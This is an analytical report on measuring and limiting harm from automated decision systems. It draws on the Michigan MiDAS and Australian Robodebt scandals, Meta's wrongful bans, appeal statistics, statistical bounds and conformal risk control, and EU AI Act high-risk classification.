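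Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified people of the accusations, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A person who never saw the messages could therefore lose the case by not answering, then lose the right to appeal by missing the deadline.

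People could owe the supposed overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a $3,000 error could become a $15,000 debt. The agency took money from people's pay and income tax refunds, according to Legal News.

### What the 93% error rate measured

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reports that this rate applies to cases the computer had decided by itself.

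The 93% figure is the share of MiDAS's fraud findings that were wrong, which means a precision of about 7%. People often misquote it as the share of all claims that MiDAS got wrong. It doesn't measure what share of honest claimants MiDAS accused or how much fraud it missed. Some of the people cleared of fraud may also have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

The agency then reviewed roughly 28,000 cases in which staff had been involved. By May 2017 it had finished 14,454 and reversed 47.5% of them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72% of those reversals. If the remaining cases had gone the same way, the two reviews together would have identified about 34,000 wrong findings, or 68% of those reviewed. The often repeated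 total of 40,000 people resembles an early agency estimate of how many people MiDAS had affected, mentioned in MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

Staff involvement seems to have helped, although the cases may have differed in other ways. A process that gets almost half its fraud findings wrong is still very bad.

The agency could have discovered the problem by properly checking a random sample of ten findings. When 93% of findings are wrong, such a sample will almost certainly include at least six wrong ones. The check would have meant asking employers for weekly wages, which might have taken a few weeks. MiDAS instead ran on its own for 22 months and produced about 31 wrong findings a day, counting only those identified in the first review.

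### Michigan's refunds and settlement

The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, but the 93% figure became public only in December 2016, when Congressman Sander Levin called for a review of all the remaining cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). By August 2017, the agency had completed its reviews and was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

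A class action that began in 2015 took much longer. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. In July 2022 the same court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The parties agreed to settle for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, one of the claimants' lawyers said that everyone in the class would get more than they had lost, with substantial extra payments for those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation.

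The class had only about 3,000 members. The 2019 ruling excluded anyone whose money the state began taking in the first 17 months, so some of the people who had waited longest got nothing from the settlement, though the agency may have refunded them separately. When an error takes a long time to detect, people can also run out of time to sue.

### How Robodebt turned correct income data into false debts

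Australia repeated the averaging error on a national scale. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, its Department of Human Services took people's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Much of what follows comes from the Federal Court of Australia's ruling on its latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

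The benefit rules in this example are simplified and invented. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A casual worker is employed for the first half of the year without claiming, then loses her job and correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$1,000 | A$0 |
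| Averaged income | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$300 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to A$2,600, even though the tax record and everything she reported are accurate. The same method would have given the right answer for somebody with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission that investigated it, pointed out in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

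The department required the recipient to explain the discrepancy, and anyone who didn't do so sufficiently owed the money. The worker above would have needed payslips showing when she had worked. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people needed records more than five years old. People who had lost their payslips, or whose employer had closed, might have been unable to show that they didn't owe the money.

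In this way the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds and collecting from bank accounts.

### Officials who already knew

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the law, which required officials to consider what people actually earned in each fortnight. By March 2015, the proposal prepared for Cabinet no longer mentioned this risk. It falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package, mostly Robodebt, to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

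An administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty were apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The government continued it for almost three more years.

Detection delay ends when someone able to stop the errors notices them. When that happened in Australia is debatable, because the 2014 advice expressed a concern rather than a firm conclusion, but on any reading most of the harm came afterwards. The assessor should therefore record a second period, from when someone with authority knows about the errors until the wrong labels stop. More monitoring would have done little to shorten that period there, because the officials already had the information and had an incentive to keep the savings.

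In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

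### Repayment up to 2026

The government refunded or cancelled the debts. A first settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million in compensation. The commission then revealed thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen, which supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. A second settlement, approved on 23 June 2026, provides another A$475 million.

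People whose money the government took for a false debt can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead, which can lead to much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a false debt materially contributed to that death. The judge wrote that no amount of money could adequately compensate for the suffering.

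The administrator expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The cost is well above the savings the government once expected, and the number registered is less than a third of the number who received unlawful debts. A remedy that people have to apply for will usually miss many of them, but the operator can send refunds to everyone it has on record.

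### What carries over to newer systems

MiDAS and Robodebt both applied fixed rules and were not modern learned models. Anyone who read Robodebt's averaging rule and tried it on one casual worker could have seen the mistake. A learned model's mistakes may not have a single cause like this, so reading its specification is less likely to reveal them, and they could take longer to detect.

A model's mistakes could also be harder to repair. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt that relied on it, whereas an operator whose model made scattered mistakes would have to reassess each case. But the unread notices, the demand for old payslips and the seized wages did not depend on how the computer reached its result. A better classifier connected to the same procedures would cause the same harm whenever it was wrong.

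### Meta's wrongful account bans

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC (*Angry, confused and worried about police*), and over 36,000 signed a petition. Meta acknowledged a fault that affected Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. Some of the people who complained may have broken the rules.

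A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to his support groups for 12 days. A 21-year-old woman in Texas, banned for over two weeks, got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office. A former teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator upheld the ban in June, but in late July Meta restored the account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked about his case, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but his Instagram account was still blocked when the BBC published its report. An assessor should therefore check that corrections last, for example by running the corrected cases through the classifier again.

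The complaints have continued. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal only to another AI system. In September, Meta restored the Instagram accounts of several LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures after a series of unexplained suspensions (Wells, 2026, *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*).

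The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took its first case about a banned account in 2026 and upheld the ban because the user had threatened a journalist. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the board's decision, also describes more than 750 public comments, many from people who couldn't appeal, had never received a reason, or had lost an appeal within moments. Some had opened a new account to pay for customer support, and Meta had banned that one too, for evading the first ban. The board considers this evidence anecdotal. It pointed out that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process decides again from the same information.

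Nobody outside Meta knows how many Instagram bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2025, the company terminated 43.7 million Instagram accounts in the European Union, 40.4 million of them automatically, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). Most of the terminations were under its "account integrity" rules, and many of the accounts were presumably fake. If one in a thousand automatic terminations was a mistake, Meta wrongly closed about 40,000 accounts in those six months.

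### What appeals can and can't show

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge moderation decisions, first with the platform and then with an independent dispute body, but the results vary widely.

| Decisions examined | Share decided against the platform |
|---|---|
| 165 million appeals to platforms, over about two years | 30% |
| Disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok closed by outside bodies, first half of 2025 | 52% |
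| Proceedings concluded by User Rights, one of these bodies | 84.4% |
| Disputes where Appeals Centre Europe, another body, saw the content | 59% |
| Account suspensions where Appeals Centre Europe saw the content | 35% |

The first two figures come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), the third from the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, and the last two from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). They cover only decisions that someone contested, so none of them is the error rate for all moderation. Appeals Centre Europe's 59% also includes many complaints that a platform had left harmful posts up.

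The centre's figure for suspensions rests on very few cases. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions. Over 5,000 were within its scope, but it had seen the content and made a decision in fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes. When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default, and it did so 7,378 times across all kinds of dispute. Counting those decisions as errors would raise its overall error rate from 59% to 88%, even though nobody had reviewed the content in the added cases. The centre's decisions aren't binding, so an account can stay suspended even after the user wins.

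Appeals miss many errors because people don't always know they have been labelled, as in Michigan, or can't spare the time and money to object. Somebody wrongly billed a few hundred dollars may pay because a lawyer would cost more. People may also have lost the account or phone number they need to appeal, and some have nowhere to appeal. For example, Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, which were among the main complaints to the Oversight Board.

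Suppose an operator suspends 1,000 accounts, 50 users appeal, and 30 win. If the appeal decisions are correct, at least 30 suspensions were wrong and at least 20 were justified, so the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 98%. The 60% success rate doesn't narrow this range, because people with strong cases may appeal more often. The operator can narrow it by rechecking a random 100 of the 950 uncontested suspensions. If 20 of those were wrong, the best estimate is 190 errors among the uncontested suspensions and 220 in total, about seven times the 30 overturned on appeal.

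A high success rate on appeal is still a good reason to draw such a sample. Michigan's auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, close to the 7% upheld in the agency's later review of automated cases. The appeals had given roughly the right rate, although only some of the accused had appealed.

### Measures to collect

The assessor can calculate the following from dated records of labels, complaints and corrections.

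| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first correction | From the first wrong label to the first one withdrawn | Longer than the harm stays reversible |
| Detection delay | From the first wrong label until someone able to stop the system knows of the problem | Complaints arrive months before any manager sees them |
| Time to stop | From that moment until the last new wrong label | Nobody has authority to pause the system |
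| Share found by the operator | Wrong labels found by its own checks, divided by all known wrong labels | Most corrections follow appeals or press enquiries |
| Share of notices seen | Notices opened or answered, divided by notices sent | The operator treats silence as an admission |
| Share of recipients told | Recipients informed of a correction, divided by all who received the label | The operator doesn't know who received it |
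| Share fully restored | Corrected people who have their money, data and records back, divided by all corrected people | The operator counts a case as closed when it withdraws the label |

Average correction times can be misleadingly low because they leave out errors that nobody has corrected yet. If an operator has corrected 60 of 100 known errors in about ten days each and left the other 40 open for a year, it can truthfully report an average of ten days. The assessor should include the open cases at their current age, which raises the average to 152 days, and also ask how long the slowest tenth of cases have taken so far.

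A new system has no such records, so the operator can run a drill before launch. The operator gives a few test accounts a wrong label without telling the staff who handle complaints, then times how long the staff take to notice, restore the accounts and inform every recipient of the label. The operator can then check the recipients' own records, since a recipient may receive the correction but never enter it.

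## Calculating a limit on the harm

The assessor can now multiply the three earlier estimates: the wrong labels per week, the weeks until somebody stops the system, and the harm per case.

The benefits office in the earlier example screens 1,000,000 claims a year and wrongly flags 19,800 eligible claimants. Over 50 working weeks, that is 396 wrong flags a week. If the office finds the fault after ten weeks, it will have wrongly flagged 3,960 people. At an average of £300 of harm each, the total is about £1.2 million. The ten weeks cover only the period in which the office keeps making wrong flags. The £300 should include the harm from the time each person waits for a correction.

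Human review can lower the first number. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the rate used earlier, about 158 a week still get through, or roughly 1,580 in ten weeks. Missed cases need a separate calculation because the harm per case is different. This classifier misses 2,000 ineligible claims a year, or about 40 a week.

### From an estimate to a limit

The figure of 3,960 depends on the classifier continuing to perform as it did in tests. A faulty update could make it flag every claim. The office receives 19,800 eligible claims a week, so one week of this would produce as many wrong flags as a normal year.

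*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes voice-recognition software that the testing organisation ETS used to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. ETS declared a result invalid only if two employees agreed, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government then cancelled visas and began deportations.

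| Scenario | Most wrong flags per week | Weeks | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier performs as tested | 396 | 10 | 3,960 |
| The same, but nobody notices for a year | 396 | 50 | 19,800 |
| A fault makes it flag every claim | 19,800 | 10 | 198,000 |
| Software allows 600 flags a week and stops after ten weeks unless a new audit finds no fault | 600 | 10 | 6,000 |

Only the last row is a limit, because it holds even if every flag is wrong. It also leaves room for normal work, since the office usually produces 556 flags a week. If the software also ends each suspension after four weeks, and the benefit is £100 a week, the office can't wrongly withhold more than £2.4 million before the audit, though this doesn't limit what a landlord does about the missing rent.

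Multiplying averages can also give the wrong estimate when the three numbers are related. Suppose two faults are equally likely, and each causes 396 wrong flags a week. The first affects people with savings, who lose £100 each and complain so quickly that the office finds the fault in two weeks. The second affects people without a phone or a fixed address, who lose £900 each, and the office takes 20 weeks to find it. Multiplying the averages (396 flags, 11 weeks and £500) gives £2.2 million. The average of the two outcomes is actually £3.6 million, because the fault that causes larger losses also takes longer to find. The assessor should therefore calculate the total loss in each scenario before averaging.

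### What an average hides

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from one decision as

E[loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

where F is a failure, H is harm, A is the level of automation and S is the severity of the harm. The middle term is the chance that a failure leads to harm, which depends on whether anything stops a wrong output before somebody acts on it. Separating it from the failure rate is useful, because an operator can improve either one. But the formula assumes that harm occurs only when the system fails. In the Dutch benefits scandal, many of the ruined parents really had made a mistake on their application, so the formula would count the harm to them as zero.

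The formula also gives only an average. Srivastava and Sah apply it to Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software in August 2012 and lost $440 million, nearly all its capital, in the 45 minutes before staff stopped it. They calculate that the installation had a 98% chance of failing, but only by treating the actual loss as the average loss, which a single event can't establish. If the chance was really 1%, their other figures would give an average loss of $4.5 million. That seems affordable, but an actual failure would still have ruined the firm.

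Averaging across people causes a similar problem. Suppose that, of the 3,960 people wrongly flagged, 3,600 lose £120 each, 356 lose £1,000 each, and four lose their homes, which the assessor values at £100,000 each. The average loss is £300, but nobody loses close to that amount.

| Measure | Result | What it helps to decide | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | £300 | How much money to set aside for compensation | Four people bear a third of the harm |
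| 99th percentile | £1,000 | What an ordinary remedy, such as a hardship payment, should cover | Everything that happens to the worst-off 1% |
| Average of the worst-off 1% | £10,900 | How much a remedy for serious cases might cost | How the harm differs within that group |
| Worst case | £100,000 | Whether the system can do something the operator would never accept | How likely it is |

An operator who looks only at the average harm could make a bad trade. A design that caused the four evictions but saved everyone else £102 each would have a lower average than one that did neither. The 99th percentile wouldn't reveal the evictions either, because they affect only about one person in a thousand.

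### Severity scales

Many assessors would rather avoid judgements such as valuing a home at £100,000. They can rate harms on a severity scale instead, but adding or averaging the ratings creates other problems.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) points out that severity ratings usually only rank harms. It studies the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates 1,498 incidents from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so an average rating of 3 has no clear meaning.

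Adjacent levels on a harm scale can be very far apart. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks on a five-level scale. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, while level 4 extends to a million deaths. The paper warns that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equally bad. A scale made for society-wide risks is also too coarse for one benefits office. For example, the loss of a family's home would fall below level 3 on the financial measure.

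Some scales use weights that are much too close together for this purpose. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) test language models for bias and weight severe, moderate and mild areas of use at 3, 2 and 1. They say the categories are subjective and that users can change the weights. If the benefits office used these weights, preventing all four evictions would count as much as preventing 12 short delays.

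Such weights barely affect the ranking of the eight models even in HALF, where a plain average of all 12 tests puts the models in almost the same order as the weighted score. The paper reports that the weights change the ranking substantially, but the scores it calls unweighted match the results of only one of the 12 tests.

A safer method is to count the people at each level and set a separate limit for each. The office might accept up to 400 people missing more than two payments but nobody losing a home. It must still judge where to set the limits, but a large number of small improvements can't cancel out an eviction.

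### When nobody has suffered severe harm yet

The four evictions in the example are invented. A real office might follow some wrongly flagged people and find no severe harm, which is reassuring only if it followed enough of them.

Suppose a share *p* of wrongly flagged people suffer severe harm. The chance that *n* people chosen at random all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the general formula, which here becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For more than about 30 people, this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

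If the office followed 300 people and none suffered severe harm, the upper limit on the rate of severe harm is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 300 suffered it. So up to 198 of the 19,800 people wrongly flagged each year may still suffer severe harm. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, or about two people a year, the office would have to follow 30,000 people, more than it wrongly flags in a year.

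The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024), a paper on drug safety. If only 30 of the 300 people were single parents, the limit for single parents is 10%. The paper also shows that the rule is weak for rare harms. If 6,000 patients take a drug for six months and none has liver failure, the upper limit is one case per 1,000 patients a year. If one person in 100,000 has liver failure each year without the drug, the trial has ruled out only an increase of more than a hundredfold.

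*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many people they studied and for how long. An eviction can take months, so following people for only four weeks would probably miss it. People who lose their homes are also hard to reach. If 30 of the 300 don't answer and the rest report no severe harm, the office has found zero severe harms among 270 people, not 300, and the 30 who didn't answer may be the ones who needed help.

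### What incident databases can and can't count

An assessor who can't follow people may search for reports about similar systems instead. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Both databases rely mainly on news reports, and neither counts the deployments that did no harm, so the assessor can't calculate a rate of harm from them or use the rule of three.

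Most harms also never reach a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to meet its definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, the database would contain one case in 64. Mengesha and colleagues describe a classifier whose harm would probably go unrecorded, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the pattern.

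The gap between recorded and actual cases can be huge. For 2024, Mengesha and colleagues found two entries in the AI Incident Database about chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm among US users. They estimate that about 2.4 million conversations that year fitted the same description. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. Both entries also concerned deaths, while most of the conversations presumably didn't end in one. But no plausible correction would bring the two numbers close together.

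A rising count doesn't have to mean rising danger, either. Reported crashes of self-driving vehicles in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while their estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. This comparison is possible because manufacturers and operators have to report certain crashes and the industry publishes mileage. An assessor will rarely find equivalent figures for a fraud classifier's errors or use.

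Percentages calculated from incidents are just as easy to misread. Hoffmann linked 89 of 200 randomly sampled incidents (45%) to errors, malfunctions or bias in the AI system, but this doesn't mean that 45% of AI systems fail. Hoffmann also notes that journalists favour striking cases, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. An assessor who finds no incidents involving a small supplier's classifier has therefore learned almost nothing about its safety. Drug regulators face the same problem, and according to Hammad and colleagues, the regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

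The Dutch, Michigan and Australian scandals are also known because so much went wrong, so they can't show how often benefits classifiers ruin people. An assessor can still use them for a worst case, because they show what can happen when a classifier fails. The number of correctly documented victims is also a minimum for the true number.

### Choosing a threshold to meet a limit

The methods so far estimate the harm of a given classifier. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced conformal risk control, which finds a threshold that keeps average harm within the limit an operator will accept.

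The office needs *n* past cases whose true answers are known. It gives each one a loss, which is zero if the classifier would have handled the case correctly and never more than a maximum, *B*. It then tries a range of thresholds. If the loss comes from wrong flags, a higher threshold is more cautious. The office chooses the least cautious threshold that satisfies

*n*/(*n* + 1) × observed average loss + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

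where α is the average loss it will accept. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

The left side is what the average would be if the office added one more case with the worst possible outcome. The formula includes this case because the next one might be that bad. The proof assumes that the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next case is then no more likely than any other to be the worst of the *n* + 1.

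Even if the office observed no losses, *B*/(*n* + 1) would have to be no more than α, so *n* must be at least *B*/α − 1. If the largest possible loss is 100 and the office accepts an average loss of 0.05, it needs 100/0.05 − 1, or 1,999 cases. With 1,998, no threshold satisfies the condition, and the method uses the most cautious setting, which here means flagging nobody. With 9,999 cases, the observed losses could total as much as 400, so up to four cases could have had the largest possible loss.

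The guarantee limits only the average loss, so a few claims can still end in the worst possible way. An average loss of 0.05 allows this for one claim in 2,000, or 500 of the office's million claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that limits the share of cases whose loss exceeds a chosen level. Keeping that share to 0.1% requires at least 999 past cases, even if none of them exceeded the level.

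The average also covers all the sets of past cases the office might have drawn, so a threshold based on one particular set can do worse. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images to set a threshold for software that marks growths in the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of each growth's area on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the software missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. It must therefore have missed more than 10% with many of the thresholds.

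The method also requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. This condition holds for wrong flags alone and for missed cases alone, but it can fail for their total because a higher threshold reduces wrong flags and increases missed cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to *B*, whatever α the operator chose. One repair, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes, replaces each case's loss with the largest loss it would have at that threshold or any more cautious one. This repair would be useless to the benefits office because the most cautious threshold flags nobody and misses every ineligible claim, so all of those claims would count as missed at every threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee can rest on a different condition,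 stability, which roughly means that leaving out one past case hardly changes the result. A simpler solution for the office is to apply the original method to wrong flags and then measure how many cases the chosen threshold misses.

The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble past ones. A guarantee based on HMRC's pilot, for example, wouldn't have covered the national rollout, which used a longer search period. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how much such a change can weaken the guarantee. If *B* is 100, a difference of 0.001 between old and new cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises the guaranteed limit by at least 0.1, which is twice the 0.05 the office had originally accepted.

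The operator also has to supply α and *B*. The mathematics works equally well for an α of 0.05 or 5, so the office has to decide how much harm is acceptable. *B* has to be an enforced maximum. If software ends every suspension after four weeks, the office can enter £400 for the payments it withholds. But if the office also sends its flags to a housing department that may do anything with them, it has no figure to enter for the harm the department might cause.

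## Deciding how the law classifies the system

Classification under the EU's AI Act depends mainly on what a system is for, while under EU data protection law it depends on how heavily people rely on the system's output. A Canadian government directive scores systems by how serious and lasting the consequences could be. The same system can be subject to light requirements under one set of rules and heavy ones under another.

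### Which uses the AI Act treats as high-risk

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it calls high-risk. A system can become high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, as some medical devices are, or a safety component of one. Or its intended purpose can appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, such as employment, public benefits and policing.

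The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interprets this list and gives examples, but it isn't binding. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of 2026. There were no reports by early December that it had.

| Use | Position in the draft | Reason |
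|---|---|---|
| Flagging benefit claims for possible fraud | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Detecting fraud in loan applications | Outside the credit-scoring category | The Act excludes the detection of financial fraud |
| Prioritising patients in an emergency department | High-risk | Listed in Annex III |
| Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid | Outside the insurance category | That category covers only risk assessment and pricing |
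| Detecting money laundering for an accounting firm | Outside the policing category | The firm is meeting its own legal duty, not acting for the police |

The label "suspected fraud" is therefore high-risk at a welfare office but usually not at a bank. A private insurer's tool for rejecting claims, such as Cigna's PxDx, would fall outside the insurance category. A platform that reports suspected abuse images because the law requires it would presumably be in the same position as the accounting firm.

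Under the Act, a system must also count as AI, meaning that it infers from its input how to generate outputs. Robodebt's averaging rule, which officials wrote in advance, probably wouldn't qualify. An assessor who finds that a system isn't high-risk under the Act has learned little about how much harm it could do.

### The four conditions for an exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the company that developed the system, exempt it even though its purpose is on the list. To qualify for the exemption, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the draft guidelines.

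| Condition | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishing the wording of a finished promotion report | Proposing a substantially different result |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed eligibility decisions for inconsistencies | Changing those decisions without proper human review |
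| (d) A preparatory task | Finding the general legal rules on a benefit | Recommending what to do about a particular claim |

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But a system that meets one of them doesn't have to pass a separate test of how dangerous it is.

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, nor is scoring a shipping container for customs checks, but scoring a benefit claimant for fraud almost certainly is. Most classifiers that evaluate people are therefore ineligible for the exemption.

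### Two ways to sort a visa file

In one of the draft's examples, software scans the documents in a visa application, sorts them into fixed folders such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. The provider could exempt it because it performs a narrow procedural task.

A second sorter receives the same documents and labels each one "useful" or "less useful". It couldn't use that exemption, even though it has fewer labels than the first. A busy officer may read the "useful" documents closely and skim the rest, so a wrong label could lead the officer to miss the letter that proves an applicant's case. A letter in the wrong folder might also go unread, but the folder's name doesn't indicate whether the letter matters.

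A tool that checks whether a job applicant belongs to the bar association and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed" can be exempt, but a background check that rates applicants as low, medium or high risk cannot, because it profiles them. The number of labels doesn't determine the exemption in these cases either. To tell the two kinds of label apart, the assessor can ask whether somebody could verify the label by looking at a document or register, or whether it expresses a judgement about what the decision-maker should believe.

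### Human reviewers and linked systems

According to the European Commission, a human reviewer doesn't make a system exempt from high-risk status, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition is high-risk even if the call-taker makes every decision. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so providing it can't make a system exempt.

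A person's role can still help to show that the task is minor. For example, software that summarises a conversation between a caseworker and a claimant can be exempt if the caseworker was present and can correct the summary. (Whether reviewers really do catch errors is a separate question, which the earlier tests address.)

The Commission also judges linked systems together. In one example, an AI module calculates how often travellers on each route overstay their visas. A simple rule-based program, which isn't AI, then applies these rates to named travellers and selects some for extra checks. Neither part would be high-risk alone, but the combination is. An exempt document sorter loses its exemption if it is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. It can keep the exemption if it is separable and its output doesn't feed into those decisions.

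The assessor should therefore classify the whole chain traced in the earlier steps. A supplier may accurately describe its product as "only a sorting module" even when the module is part of a system that the law classifies differently.

### Records, registration and dates

A provider that claims an exemption has to document its assessment before launch. The record states the system's purpose and explains why that purpose is on the high-risk list, which condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. Authorities can ask for this record and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

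The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dropped the requirement that the entry include a summary of the provider's reasons and a list of countries where the system is available. The entry still states which condition the provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. An operator that buys an exempted system should ask for the full assessment before signing the contract.

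The same law postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems covered by product safety law, the rules start on 2 August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards that explain how to comply. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

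Some operators will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty begins on 2 December 2027 too, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Should providers decide for themselves?

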